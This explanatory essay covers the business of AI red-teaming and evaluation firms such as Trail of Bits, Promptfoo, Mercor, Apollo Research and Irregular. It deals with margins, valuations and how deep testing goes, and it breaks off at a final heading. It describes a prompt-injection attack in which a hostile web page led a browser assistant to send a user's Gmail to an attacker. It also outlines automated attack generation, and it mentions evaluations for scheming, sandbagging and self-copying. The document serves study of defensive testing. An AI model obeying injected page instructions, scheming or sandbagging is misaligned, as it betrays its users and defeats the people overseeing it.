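# AI red-teaming and evaluation firms: skilled labour, investors' preference for software margins, and the depth of testing

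## What these firms sell and how investors read their margins

AI red-teaming and evaluation firms look for faults in AI models or supply the expert material that developers use to train and test them. Their main customers are the frontier labs, which develop the most capable models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and businesses that build products on those models. Some are security consultancies that have added AI to their older lines of work, and others are venture-backed start-ups. They mostly sell skilled people's time, and every hour they sell costs them money, whereas a software company can sell another copy of its program for very little. Venture investors usually pay more for software revenue, and people in the field disagree about how that preference affects the testing.

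### Red-teaming, expert data and bespoke evaluation

Red-teaming means attacking or provoking an AI system to find its failures before others do. In April 2025 the AI search company Perplexity had the security consultancy Trail of Bits attack Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant, before its launch. The assistant could read pages and act in the browser much as a person would. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the team first built a threat model, a map of which parts of the system trust one another and how private data could leak between them, and used it to guide the attacks. The testers found four ways a hostile web page could make the assistant send a user's Gmail messages to an attacker when the user had asked only for a summary of the page. Perplexity received the threat model and working demonstrations of the attacks,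 closed the gaps before launch, and still uses the threat-modelling method in its own testing.

According to Trail of Bits' catalogue, *AI/ML Security*, cryptographers, application security engineers and systems specialists join the firm's machine-learning team on every engagement. The four AI reviews that the firm lists publicly took between two and five person-weeks each (a person-week is one specialist's work for one week). The customer gets a written report, runnable demonstrations of each flaw, scanning rules for its own code, test programs that it can keep running, and a second check after it makes repairs. The review of OpenClaw, a framework for AI agents, took three person-weeks in September 2026. It found 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two of them of high severity, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). AI tools did part of the searching, and people checked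 the results.

Some jobs are much larger. Ten NCC Group consultants spent a total of 100 person-days between April and September 2025 reviewing the design, cryptography and code of Google's Private AI Compute, a system for running AI on users' data in Google's data centres (NCC Group, 2025). They did not try to make a model misbehave, but few AI security jobs have such a detailed public record of how the time was spent. The longest stage took 44 person-days, and writing and reviewing the public summary took 15.

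Expert data is the questions, answers, grades and scoring guides that paid specialists write so that developers can train or test models. Mercor, a San Francisco company that began in 2023 by matching engineers with start-ups, now finds scientists, doctors and lawyers for this work. *Mercor*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that an AI system interviews each candidate for about twenty minutes and that those who pass work as contractors. Mercor sets their pay project by project, and it has averaged more than $85 an hour. A single project can take on more than 5,000 contractors. A lab can keep ordering data for as long as it trains models, whereas a red-teaming job ends with a report.

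The lab receives a set of worked cases. One of Mercor's sets contains nearly 2,000 cases of multi-step professional work. A model trained on it ranked first on the corporate-law part of APEX, a benchmark of professional tasks, with 26.6 percent correct on the first attempt. Mercor also built the benchmark, so the result is better evidence about the kind of tasks Mercor sets than about legal work in general.

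A bespoke evaluation is a test designed for one model, customer or risk, rather than a standard test run on many. In July 2026, for example, the London evaluator Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, which is a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend. It compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with versions saved before release. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that the new model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models in the comparison. The comparison does not show how dangerous those other models are.

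Apollo Research starts such a campaign about every two weeks, with thousands of test runs in each, according to its job advertisement *Evaluations Engineer* (2025). A single campaign may well last longer or shorter than two weeks.

In practice, attacking a model and measuring it overlap. Irregular, a firm that tests how well models can hack, does both. The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* describes a typical job, in which Irregular tells a model to carry out a cyberattack inside an isolated computer environment. Sometimes the task is impossible, and the score depends on the methods the model tries. The firm then recommends safeguards to the developer.

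### Gross margin and the costs that count

Gross margin is the share of revenue that remains after a firm has paid the direct cost of delivering its work:

**gross margin = (revenue − direct costs) ÷ revenue**

Direct costs are those a firm takes on to serve a customer. For a testing firm, they include specialists' pay for the weeks they spend on the job, outside contractors' fees, and computing, since each attack on a model and each automated grading of the reply uses processor time. Accountants list research, sales, rent and executives' salaries separately, as operating expenses, so a firm can have a high gross margin and still lose money.

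Software sellers in this market have direct costs too. Promptfoo makes a tool that automatically generates attacks and runs them against a customer's AI product. Large customers pay a subscription and can buy extra "probes", which are single requests to the product being tested. Sacra classes the dashboards, access controls and reports as high-margin software, and the generation and grading of attacks as lower-margin because every probe uses computing. Installing the tool on a customer's own machines also takes some labour. Sacra warns that more frequent scanning could reduce the margin further, so a company like Promptfoo would probably have somewhat lower margins than investors expect from pure software.

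Firms have some discretion over which costs they count as direct and which as research. Apollo's advertisement is for an engineer who would run evaluation campaigns and also build and automate the organisation's testing infrastructure. Pay for the time spent on campaigns is a direct cost, but pay for the time spent building is arguably research. A commercial firm with staff like this could book all of their pay as research, which would raise its gross margin without changing its revenue or total spending. Anyone comparing two firms' margins needs to know how each one books the pay of staff who do both jobs.

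### One engagement, in invented numbers

Suppose a red-teaming firm bills a customer $200,000 for one engagement (all figures here are invented). Three specialists work on it for four weeks, and their pay and benefits cost the firm $7,500 per person per week, or $90,000 in total. Computing adds $10,000, bringing direct costs to $100,000 and the gross margin to 50 percent.

A software seller earns the same $200,000 from one customer's annual subscription and spends $40,000 on computing and customer support, for a margin of 80 percent. In this example, each company wins fifty such customers in a year, and investors apply a revenue multiple (valuation divided by annual revenue) of 2 to the red-teaming firm and 8 to the software seller.

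| Invented figures | Red-teaming firm | Software seller |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per customer | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Direct costs per customer | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Gross margin | 50% | 80% |
| Annual revenue, fifty customers | $10 million | $10 million |
| Annual gross profit | $5 million | $8 million |
| Revenue multiple | 2 | 8 |
| Valuation | $20 million | $80 million |

The difference in margins explains only part of this fourfold gap. If investors paid the same price for each dollar of gross profit, the software seller would be worth 1.6 times as much as the red-teaming firm, or $32 million. Investors pay the other $48 million because they expect subscriptions to renew without a new sale each time and revenue to grow faster than costs. A red-teaming firm that raised its margin to 80 percent but still had to win every job anew would not necessarily get the software multiple.

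The 50 percent margin depends on how the firm classifies its labour costs. If it books one of the three specialists on each engagement as a researcher, direct costs per engagement fall by $30,000 and the margin rises to 65 percent. Counting idle time as a direct cost would instead lower the margin to 36.5 percent. Fifty engagements need 600 person-weeks, so if each specialist can bill 40 weeks in the year, the firm must employ fifteen people and pay them for all 52. Their pay then comes to $5.85 million instead of $4.5 million.

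### Which revenue the multiple applies to

In a labour marketplace, gross revenue is all that customers pay, and net revenue is what is left after the marketplace pays its contractors. In another invented case, customers pay $100 million in a year and contractors receive $65 million of it. A $700 million valuation is then 7 times gross revenue, or 20 times net revenue. The margin is 35 percent of gross revenue, but close to 100 percent of net revenue if the marketplace has few other direct costs. According to Sacra, Mercor's contractors receive 60 to 70 percent of what customers pay, so Mercor's headline revenue is about three times what it keeps.

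A run rate is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. When a company is growing fast, its run rate can be far higher than the revenue it has earned over the past year. Mercor took in $614 million gross in the first half of 2026, while Sacra put its annualised figure for June at $2 billion. A small red-teaming firm's run rate can swing widely because its revenue arrives unevenly. If it had two of the invented $200,000 engagements in March and none in April, its run rate would fall from $4.8 million to zero. Subscription revenue comes in evenly, so a run rate describes a software seller more accurately, which is perhaps one more reason investors find such companies easier to value.

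### Why a venture fund cares about headcount

A venture fund buys shares in young companies, expects many of them to fail, and depends on a few very large successes to repay its own investors. Suppose a $100 million fund owns 10 percent of one company and needs that holding to return $200 million, twice the fund's size. The company has to be worth $2 billion. At the invented multiple of 8 times annual revenue, the software seller needs $250 million of revenue a year to reach that value. At a multiple of 2, the red-teaming firm needs $1 billion, or 5,000 engagements a year, which would require 1,500 specialists each billing 40 weeks a year.

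Hiring skilled researchers would be the hard part of expanding such a firm. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Trail of Bits committed its whole security research organisation to the opening push of OpenAI's programme to find and repair flaws in other people's software. A consultancy that takes on a job that large presumably has few researchers left for other clients until it ends, whereas a software seller can meet a sudden large order by buying more computing.

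So the fund wants growth without matching growth in headcount more because of arithmetic than because it dislikes services. A red-teaming firm with forty specialists and steady customers can be a good business for its owners and still be too small to matter to a fund that holds a tenth of it. A firm that has taken the fund's money therefore has a reason to change. It can productize, turning work it did afresh for each customer into a standard product for many. It can look for customers who buy in greater volume. Or it can grow through contractors, as Mercor has, with more than 30,000 active in a week and a permanent staff in the hundreds.

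A firm's legal form can only partly protect it from this pressure. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. Its directors can weigh that purpose against profit, but it can still sell shares to venture funds, which expect the same returns from it as from any other company.

### Evaluation depth

Whether any of this matters for safety depends on what a test can establish. Evaluation depth is how far a test can settle a safety question, and it has four components:

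- **Skilled hours:** how much time qualified people spend on the test.
- **Access to the system:** what the evaluators can see and use, from the public product alone to unreleased models, records and staff.
- **Tailoring to the risk:** how closely the test fits the particular model, product or danger.
- **Follow-up of findings:** whether anyone repairs the faults and checks the repairs.

Hours are the easiest of these to count, but they can mislead. NCC Group spent 15 days on a public summary, which may have been useful to Google's users, but NCC Group found no flaws in that time. AI tools also make hours harder to compare over time, since three person-weeks with automated search may cover more than three person-weeks did in 2023.

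Access varies more widely. Promptfoo's tool can test a product from outside, by sending requests and reading the replies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had much more access when it worked on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent between May and August 2025. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave it prototypes of unreleased safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and the models that monitor for safety. Apollo Research argues that even a thorough test of the finished model is insufficient for scheming, and that outsiders should examine how the developer trained it: the intermediate versions, the training tasks, the reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo intends to do such assessments itself, so its argument deserves close scrutiny, though not dismissal. It has also called for embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside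 a developer for weeks or months with access to its models, records and staff.

The threat model for Comet tailored the attacks to the way that browser handled a user's data. Apollo's list of tests for Meta's Muse Spark, published in May 2026, included sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and attempts by the model to copy itself elsewhere, neither of which is on its list for GPT-5.6 Sol. Promptfoo works from a library of 134 attack modules. Customers can add their own, but the product is economical because it runs the same modules for everyone.

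Follow-up is the easiest component to drop, because the customer already has the report by then. Without a retest, though, a developer can't be sure that its fixes worked. Trail of Bits retests fixes as part of its engagements and notes that its competitors only sometimes do. In the OpenClaw review, the developers fixed every flaw that called for action and included the fixes in released versions.

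### Three positions on the pressure

Advocates of automation argue that AI products are too numerous and change too quickly for specialists to test by hand. They think a firm does the most good by building its experts' skill into software that runs continuously, and that investors are right to reward this. Defenders of labour-based companies argue that developers will keep paying for human judgement that their models lack, and that a company can become very large on modest margins if enough customers want the work. Critics of sales pressure argue that pursuing software-like revenue draws evaluators towards tests that are cheap to repeat and easy to sell, and away from the slow, specific work inside the labs that the hardest safety questions require.

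## The case for turning expert testing into software

Investors worried about labour costs in AI companies before there was much of a market for AI red-teaming. In *The New Business of AI (and How It's Different From Traditional Software)*, Casado and Bornstein (2020) wrote that the AI start-ups they worked with at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) often had gross margins of 50 to 60 percent, compared with 60 to 80 percent or more for subscription software and 30 to 50 percent for services. All three figures predate ChatGPT, and the AI figure is the least certain because it came from interviews with several founders, while the other two came from public companies' figures.

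The costs of computing and human labour kept the start-ups' margins down. Computing often took a quarter of revenue or more, and many companies spent another 10 to 15 percent on cleaning and labelling data. Some also needed staff to step in when the model could not handle a case. Casado and Bornstein doubted that automation would close the gap with software margins, because a person or a model has to process every input, and both cost money.

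The essay also warns about service work. A services firm must staff each new project, can sell it only once, and can reuse little of what it builds for the next customer. An AI company could end up in the same position after its first five or ten sales, as special cases took up more of its engineers' time. For example, two car makers that both wanted to detect defects might need different training data just because their cameras were in different places. The essay recommends sharing one model among all customers, picking narrow problems and not hiding the cost of human labour in the research budget. It also tells founders to "embrace services" where the market wants them, so it doesn't oppose selling labour in every case.

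Investors at a16z have since written more tolerantly about low margins early in a company's life. Schmidt (2025), in *Trading Margin for Moat*, points to ServiceNow and Workday, two software companies that did extensive set-up work for their customers. Their gross margins were 63.2 and 54.1 percent when they went public, and 79 and 75 percent in 2024. Both are among the most successful companies of their generation, so they are stronger evidence that margins can rise this much than that they usually do. a16z's *Questioning Margins is a Boring Cliche* likewise argues that low margins today don't doom a company, though it accepts that investors should mark down a business whose margins stay low. But according to Notable Capital, another venture firm, even early start-ups still have to show gross margins of 70 percent or more to attract funding.

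In *The Palantirization of everything*, Andrusko (2026), also at a16z, discusses start-ups that copy the data company Palantir by placing engineers inside customers' organisations. He thinks most of them are on course to become expensive services businesses with software valuations. He would let a start-up do whatever custom work its first three to five customers need, provided that it sets time limits and aims to turn the custom code into reusable templates every quarter. He warns that founders who plan to turn this work into a product later may never do it, and he asks them whether a mature customer needs less engineering work by the third year. A red-teaming firm could pass that test if it reused attacks from each engagement in the next.

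### Too few experts for too many releases

The founders argue for software more because it can bring testing to more developers than because of its margins. Ian Webster, who started Promptfoo, previously led a team at the chat company Discord that released AI products to 200 million users. In the podcast *Democratizing Generative AI Red Teams* (Webster and Midha, 2024), he said that only about five big labs were using specialised red teams and that "the rest of us are left in the dark". He wanted free tools that any developer could use.

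Companies that sell automated testing often argue for it by pointing to the limits of hiring. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo Raises $18.4M Series A to Build the Definitive AI Security Stack*, "Manual testing can't keep pace." Palo Alto Networks' *Stop Guessing* says, "You can't hire enough people to test every version of every model."

Companies that sell automated testing have an interest in promoting it, but the arithmetic supports their case. Sacra gives the example of a team that scans 50 AI applications every week, or 2,600 scans a year. The AI reviews that Trail of Bits lists publicly took at least two person-weeks each. At that rate, 2,600 reviews would take at least 5,200 person-weeks, or 130 specialists each billing 40 weeks a year, for a single customer. Nobody would commission a full review after every small edit, so the realistic alternative to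 frequent automated tests is an occasional expert report, with little or no testing in between.

A report from expert testers can also go out of date. Developers rewrite the system's instructions, connect it to a new tool or switch to a newer model, and any of these changes can reopen an old vulnerability or create a new one. If a product changes weekly, a three-week engagement may end with a report on a version that has already been replaced. An automated test can run on the new version before it ships.

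When the vendor adds an attack to its library, all its customers can use it. By December 2025 Promptfoo served more than 80 Fortune 500 companies and 200,000 developers, according to *How Promptfoo is restoring trust and security in generative AI* (2025) by Insight Partners, Promptfoo's lead investor. The company's customer counts are imprecise; the July 2025 funding announcement, for example, gives both "more than 30" and "40+" Fortune 500 companies. Even at the lowest figure, one new attack reaches far more products than one consultant's report. The protection this provides depends on how well automated tests match skilled people, which researchers have begun to measure.

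Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that attack techniques have multiplied faster than any human operator can learn to use them. Investors also continue to fund automation in neighbouring fields. In March 2026 the start-up RunSybil raised $40 million for AI agents that hack company software to find its weaknesses (Goldman, 2026, *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*).

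### From one finding to a product

Promptfoo's documentation covers the whole process. One example, in *Preventing False Positives*, is a chatbot that answers employees' questions. Ordinary employees may ask about holidays and expenses, but the chatbot must not tell them about colleagues or planned acquisitions. Suppose a specialist gets it to reveal a colleague's pay.

A consultancy that found a flaw would put it in a report. A firm that wants a product also saves the request, the reply and the specialist's reason for calling it a failure, in a form that a program can run again. Nobody then has to be paid to find the flaw again, and checking a repair takes minutes. The guidance for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, is to keep every successful attack and rerun it after each change to a prompt or tool. The specialist has to decide which failures are worth saving, and a hunch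 that something looked odd will probably be left out.

The saved attack fits one chatbot, so the firm next separates the weakness from the details of the case. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes two kinds of module for this: plugins, which each cover one type of weakness, such as exposure of personal data, and strategies, which are ways of delivering an attack, such as encoding it or spreading it over a conversation. Ten plugins with five requests each make 50 tests, and applying four strategies to each test makes 200. An expert who adds a fifth strategy therefore adds 50 tests without writing any of them. The firm saves the cost of designing tests for each customer, but it has decided in advance which types of weakness to look for. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins, more than the 134 in Sacra's profile.

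A model then writes versions of the attack for each customer, which saves hours of expert drafting. The customer describes who uses the application, what data and tools it can reach and what it must never do, and the software passes this description to the attacking model. If an attempt fails, the model uses the record of that attempt to write another. In the basic design, the test stops after the first success or a preset number of attempts, whereas a consultant might carry on to see how much damage the flaw allows. The customer's description also determines what the attacks focus on. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* calls it the most important part of the set-up and says it should include everything a human red-teamer would need to start work. A human red-teamer could also ask questions or notice that the description was wrong.

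Another model grades the replies. This may be the largest saving, because somebody would otherwise have to read thousands of them. At GRT 2, a red-teaming event, judges worked through the weekend to assess each submission by hand, according to *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An automated grader needs a definition of failure before the test begins. Customers can supply sample replies. For an assistant that has no authority to book flights, for example, a refusal passes and a confirmed booking fails. Customers may still have to correct some grades by hand, and the documentation warns them that "Promptfoo can't read your mind." CSET thinks that automation suits clearly bounded exercises, but that deciding what counts as harm will often still take subject experts.

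The customer then builds the test into its release process, the automatic checks that new code passes through before users get it. The customer doesn't have to negotiate or schedule an engagement, and developers see a failure while they still remember the change that caused it. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* has sample settings for daily security scans and for two rules that block a release, one when fewer than 95 percent of tests pass and a stricter one after any failure. The 95 percent rule would release a version that fails 10 tests out of 200, even if one of those failures exposes payroll data. A consultant would judge how serious the failures were, but the customer sets this threshold before seeing them.

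Finally, the vendor charges by use. Promptfoo's unit is the probe, so nobody has to estimate and quote for each job. Promptfoo's *Open Source Limits* explains that each turn of a conversation counts separately. A scan of 50 single-request tests uses 50 probes, or 1,500 a month if it runs daily. If every test takes three exchanges, the monthly total is 4,500. This pricing fixes a judgement about what a unit of testing is worth. A probe that repeats yesterday's result counts the same as one that finds a new flaw, so the vendor earns more from frequent testing whether or not it finds anything.

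### What Promptfoo charges for, and who still does the work

Webster began Promptfoo as a side project and worked on it alone for two years before Michael D'Angelo joined as co-founder. The open-source tool is still free, and Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* lists a limit of 10,000 red-teaming probes a month. A small team that scans one chatbot every day would stay well within that limit, but testing four chatbots with 4,500 probes each would exceed it.

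Larger organisations pay an individually quoted price for the enterprise version, which adds shared dashboards, continuous monitoring, access controls and a higher probe limit. The on-premise version runs on the customer's own machines, for organisations that can't send their data elsewhere. The free version replaces much of the usual selling, because developers have often used the tool on real work before their team asks for a quote. OpenAI, which has since bought the company, keeps the open-source tool and offers enterprises a managed service called OpenAI Red Teaming, according to OpenAI's *Red teaming*.

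Promptfoo still provides professional services to enterprise customers and assigns a deployment engineer to on-premise customers. Sacra considers this work necessary for buyers in healthcare, finance and government. Much more of the labour has moved to customers, whose staff describe the application, write the sample grades, set the thresholds and correct mistakes. This is a real saving if they know the application better than a visiting consultant would. But the vendor's direct costs don't include their time, so part of the improvement in gross margin comes from shifting the cost of the work to customers.

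### Why every attack uses computing

Replaying a fixed list of attacks costs the vendor almost nothing, as with ordinary software, but a model has to generate each new attack word by word on expensive processors. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), by the security consultancy NVISO, describes a test that uses three models. One writes the attack, the target replies and a third grades the reply. The customer pays to run the target, which is its own application. Promptfoo runs the other two by default, according to its *Configuring Inference*. Customers can use their own model accounts for some plugins, but others, including the medical and financial ones, work only through Promptfoo's servers.

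Suppose, using invented numbers, that a customer pays $50,000 a year and runs a million probes. Support costs the vendor $5,000 and computing costs one cent per probe, so direct costs are $15,000 and the gross margin is 70 percent. If the customer doubles its testing and still pays $50,000, direct costs rise to $25,000 and the margin falls to 50 percent. If the vendor instead charges four cents for each extra probe, revenue rises to $90,000 and the margin is about 72 percent. So a vendor that wants customers to test constantly has good reason to charge by the probe, as Promptfoo does.

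Casado and Bornstein had predicted that reducing human work would raise computing costs, and this design supports their prediction. Advocates answer that computing keeps getting cheaper. Around the middle of 2025, a16z wrote that the cost of running models at a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of between 10 and more than 100 in the previous 18 months. Specialists' pay has not fallen similarly. However, better attackers use up some of the saving because they call models more often for each attack.

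### Adding attacks that nobody foresaw

Defenders of testing software say that experts keep adding to it, in response to the objection that it tests only for what its makers foresaw. Steven Klein, an engineer at Promptfoo, is a good example. He began his career as a penetration tester, someone who breaks into clients' systems with their permission. His *Next Generation of Red Teaming for LLM Agents* (Klein, 2025) describes how the company's older attacks failed against newer customer-service agents. The attacks tried to talk the model into handing over another customer's data, but ordinary code outside the model decided whose data the model could fetch, so persuading it achieved nothing.

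Klein's team rebuilt the attacker to follow a penetration tester's methods. The attacker first establishes what the target can do, then ranks possible attacks by the harm they could cause, and stores its findings for later in the test. After a success, it keeps looking for more sensitive information. Each round takes several model calls, with separate agents to attack, judge and replan. Klein gives examples of tactics the system devised during testing, so it can go beyond a script, but he reports no measured comparison with the older version.

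This means Promptfoo can serve a hundred customers or a thousand with the same team. It needs more experts as new kinds of weakness appear, whereas a consultancy needs more as it wins customers. Sacra argues that Promptfoo's large community of developers runs into new failures faster than any internal research team could, and that Promptfoo can add those attacks to the library for everyone. I expect this to work best for common products such as support chatbots, where many users have similar problems. It helps less with a flaw that nobody has noticed, or with an unreleased model that only its developer can use.

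Some tools let an expert take over. The British company Faculty has one that turns a single starting prompt into many graded conversations, any of which a specialist can continue by hand (*Beyond manual red teaming*). This brings back some of the labour cost, but only for conversations worth a specialist's time. Webster makes a similar concession about his own product, Promptfoo. He recommends it for continuous security testing, but recommends PyRIT, Microsoft's free red-teaming toolkit, for custom deep work (*Promptfoo vs PyRIT*).

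## The case for building large companies on expert labour

Some investors and founders think expert labour can support very large companies, even though it costs far more to deliver than software. Their argument is based on total profit. A company with $1 billion of revenue and a 33 percent gross margin has $330 million left after direct costs. A software company with an 80 percent gross margin needs about $412 million of revenue to match that. If customers will spend several times as much on finished work as on tools, a company selling finished work can grow large despite its lower margin.

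### Selling the work instead of the tool

The venture capitalist Julien Bek sets out the argument in Sequoia Capital's *Services* (2026). He estimates that companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar on software. In his example, a business pays $10,000 a year for accounting software and $120,000 for an accountant to close the books. A start-up that closes the books itself competes for the larger sum, and its costs fall as models improve. If it sold accounting software instead, it would compete for the smaller sum, and the next general-purpose model might do the same job as its product.

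Bek advises founders to begin with work that customers already outsource, because customers have a budget for it and changing suppliers is easier than replacing staff. He names Mercor among the emerging leaders in recruitment and staffing. He also expects many of the AI software companies that grew fastest in 2025 to try selling finished work in 2026, although they would then compete with their own customers. Harvey, which sells legal software to law firms, is already moving towards selling finished work.

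Foundation Capital's *AI leads a service as software paradigm shift* values the services-as-software opportunity at $4.6 trillion. Half of that is the world's salaries in sales and marketing, software engineering, security and human resources, and the other half is spending on outsourced services. Garg and Gupta (2025) report in *The $4.6T Services-as-Software opportunity*, also from Foundation Capital, that thousands of start-ups had launched AI agents to do such jobs from end to end by July 2025.

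These totals measure what the work costs now, and a supplier that does it with AI will probably charge much less. The newsletter writer Linas, replying to Bek, claims that companies spend only three cents on AI for every dollar they stop spending on people. At that rate, the $4.6 trillion would become $138 billion of spending on AI. But a company that sells finished work can charge for more than the AI in it, so three cents may be too low for the businesses Bek has in mind.

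Investors have backed this idea with large sums. Thrive Holdings buys accounting and IT firms outright and places its own AI engineers inside them. In August 2026 it raised $2 billion from SoftBank at a $12 billion valuation (Dina, 2026, *Thrive Holdings raises $2bn at a $12bn valuation*).

Bek's argument is a problem for a company that sells human expertise. He distinguishes "intelligence", meaning work that follows complicated rules, from judgement, which takes experience and taste, and he expects AI to take over more and more of the judgement. On his account, a service becomes more profitable because it needs fewer people. Brendan Foody, who runs Mercor, predicts that people will remain in demand. His *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) argues that the need for specialised knowledge compounds as models improve. The United States has more than 800 occupations,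 he writes, each with tasks on which nobody has yet evaluated a model, and an AI agent must also learn how a particular company does its work. Both men could be right for some years if better models create new tasks for experts faster than they make the old ones unnecessary, and a company built on expert labour depends on that continuing.

### Mercor's accounts

Mercor is the best-documented test of this case. Its financial documents show $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That was 70 percent more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for that year. About 91 percent of the first-half revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others use to build products. The customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind,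 and newer labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

Mercor's run rate has grown even faster. Early in 2026 the company reported $83.3 million of revenue in a month, or $1 billion a year, according to Gazetteer SF, which cited Forbes. The run rate reached $2 billion in June, and Sacra's estimate for the end of October is $3 billion.

Mercor's gross margin was about 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to a summary of the documents by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026). The company has told investors to expect 46 percent in 2027 and 56 percent in 2030 as it grows and sells a different mix of work. Even the 2030 figure would fall within the range a16z found for AI start-ups in 2020 and below the usual range for software.

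The profits on record are small. Mercor made a profit of $6 million in the first half of 2025, and by early 2026 it was reportedly taking in more cash than it spent. It did not need heavy losses to grow, at least in that period, but a modest price cut for one large customer could have wiped out that profit.

Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on inference, the computing that runs AI models, as on employees' salaries. If contractors received two-thirds of revenue in the second quarter and the gross margin was 33 percent, payments to contractors made up almost all direct costs, so Mercor presumably books most of its inference spending as an operating expense. If some of that computing is part of delivering the work, the gross margin should be lower.

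Mercor forecasts gross revenue of close to $69 billion in 2030, with 57 percent from the world's 2,000 largest companies and less than a third from foundation-model makers, according to Zhou Yixiao's (2026) profile of the company on Sina. At a 56 percent margin, that would leave nearly $39 billion a year after direct costs. Contrary Research, which studies private companies, cites an estimate of only $17.1 billion for the entire data-labelling industry in 2030. That estimate is probably too low, since its figure for 2024 is only $3.8 billion and Mercor alone now has a run rate of $3 billion. But most of Mercor's forecast depends on ordinary companies buying custom evaluations and model training in huge volume, which they have barely begun to do.

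### The $20 billion valuation

In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. According to Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, some of the money went to employees who sold shares, and the company has not disclosed how much was new capital.

The revenue multiple depends on the period and on whether revenue includes the contractors' share. The table assumes that Mercor keeps 30 to 40 percent of gross revenue, in line with Sacra's estimate.

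| Basis for annual revenue | Gross revenue | Multiple of gross | Net revenue | Multiple of net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026, doubled | $1.23 billion | 16 | $370–490 million | 41–54 |
| June 2026 run rate | $2 billion | 10 | $600–800 million | 25–33 |
| October 2026 run rate (estimate) | $3 billion | 7 | $0.9–1.2 billion | 17–22 |

Investors paid about 7 times revenue for Mercor based on the October estimate of gross revenue, or at least 41 times based on what the company kept in its first-half accounts. The October figure is a better guide to the present size of a company growing this fast, but it is an outside estimate for a single month.

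Investors have been paying less for each dollar of Mercor's revenue. By Contrary Research's figures, they valued it at $10 billion in October 2025, or 22 times its gross run rate of about $450 million. Over the next year the run rate rose more than sixfold while the valuation doubled. This increase despite a lower multiple is the best evidence that a company with a one-third margin can still reach venture scale, but Mercor needed very fast growth just to double its valuation.

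There is also a dispute about whether to call the revenue recurring. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) usually means the yearly value of subscriptions in force. In 2025 Mercor told investors that it would reach $500 million of ARR sooner than the maker of Cursor, an AI coding tool, did. Data Phoenix, which reported this, describes Mercor's income as hourly finder's fees. A customer that pays by the hour can stop when the project ends, so the contracts do not seem to guarantee that the revenue will recur.

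Sacra complains that the gross figure can confuse investors and customers, but reporting it is not improper in itself. US accounting rules let a company report everything the customer pays if it controls the service before the customer receives it, and only its fee if it merely arranges the sale. Mercor recruits, vets and manages its experts, so it has some argument for the gross figure. In Mercor's defence, the labs have also kept ordering more. By July 2026 Foody was using the term "annualized revenue", which does not imply renewal.

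### Companies that moved towards labour

Several companies have done the opposite of what advocates of automation recommend. Handshake has run an online recruiting platform for students since 2014 and entered the market for AI training data in 2025. The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* reports that Handshake's gross annualised revenue from that work rose to nearly $1 billion during 2026, from $550 million in January and $5 million to $10 million a year earlier. Handshake already had 18 million students and alumni on its platform, and the labs wanted educated people who could assess answers in their own subjects.

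Micro1 began in 2022 with an AI interviewer that employers used to screen job applicants. It then turned to expert data, and its annual run rate grew from $7 million to more than $100 million during 2025. Turing used software to match companies with programmers until OpenAI hired it to help train models to write code. It had about $300 million of annual revenue and was profitable when it raised money in March 2025 at a $2.2 billion valuation, about 7 times revenue.

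All three companies already had software for finding and vetting people, so moving into expert data took less rebuilding than it would for a company that had only sold dashboards. Their software finds workers faster, but customers still pay mainly for the workers' time. Handshake, like Mercor, reports revenue before deducting what it pays workers.

Surge AI may be the strongest example. Founded in 2020, it took in more than $1.2 billion in 2024 by supplying expert-written data to customers including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. Contrary Research reports that it has been profitable since its founding and has grown without outside investment. Scale AI, a better-known rival that had raised $1.6 billion, took in less in 2024, about $870 million. Surge AI's results support the claim that expert labour can sustain a large company. They also suggest that a company with paying customers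 early on can avoid venture investors and their pressure to resemble a software company.

### A red-teaming firm with the same customers

Irregular shows how investors treat a company whose main work is testing. The Information's *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired it to find out how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud. The founders told the Israeli newspaper Calcalist that they also do research with the largest labs, and the UK government is a client.

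In September 2025 Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million, led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and put its annual revenue in the "millions". A year later it was raising money at a $1.5 billion valuation in a round led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026). Irregular has not published a revenue figure for 2026. Even if its revenue had grown tenfold from almost $10 million, the top of the "millions", to about $100 million, the valuation would be 15 times revenue, so investors can hardly be valuing the company on its current revenue.

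Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* explains the company's appeal to investors. Irregular's staff work side by side with the labs, so they learn about new models' abilities and the resulting threats before other security companies do. Sequoia presumably hopes that Irregular can sell defences to many more customers once those threats reach ordinary businesses. If so, it is funding close work with a few labs partly to reach that larger market later. Red-teamers who want to keep doing that work have a reason to welcome such investors, but also some reason to ask how long the investors will be content to fund it.

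### Few customers and sudden stops

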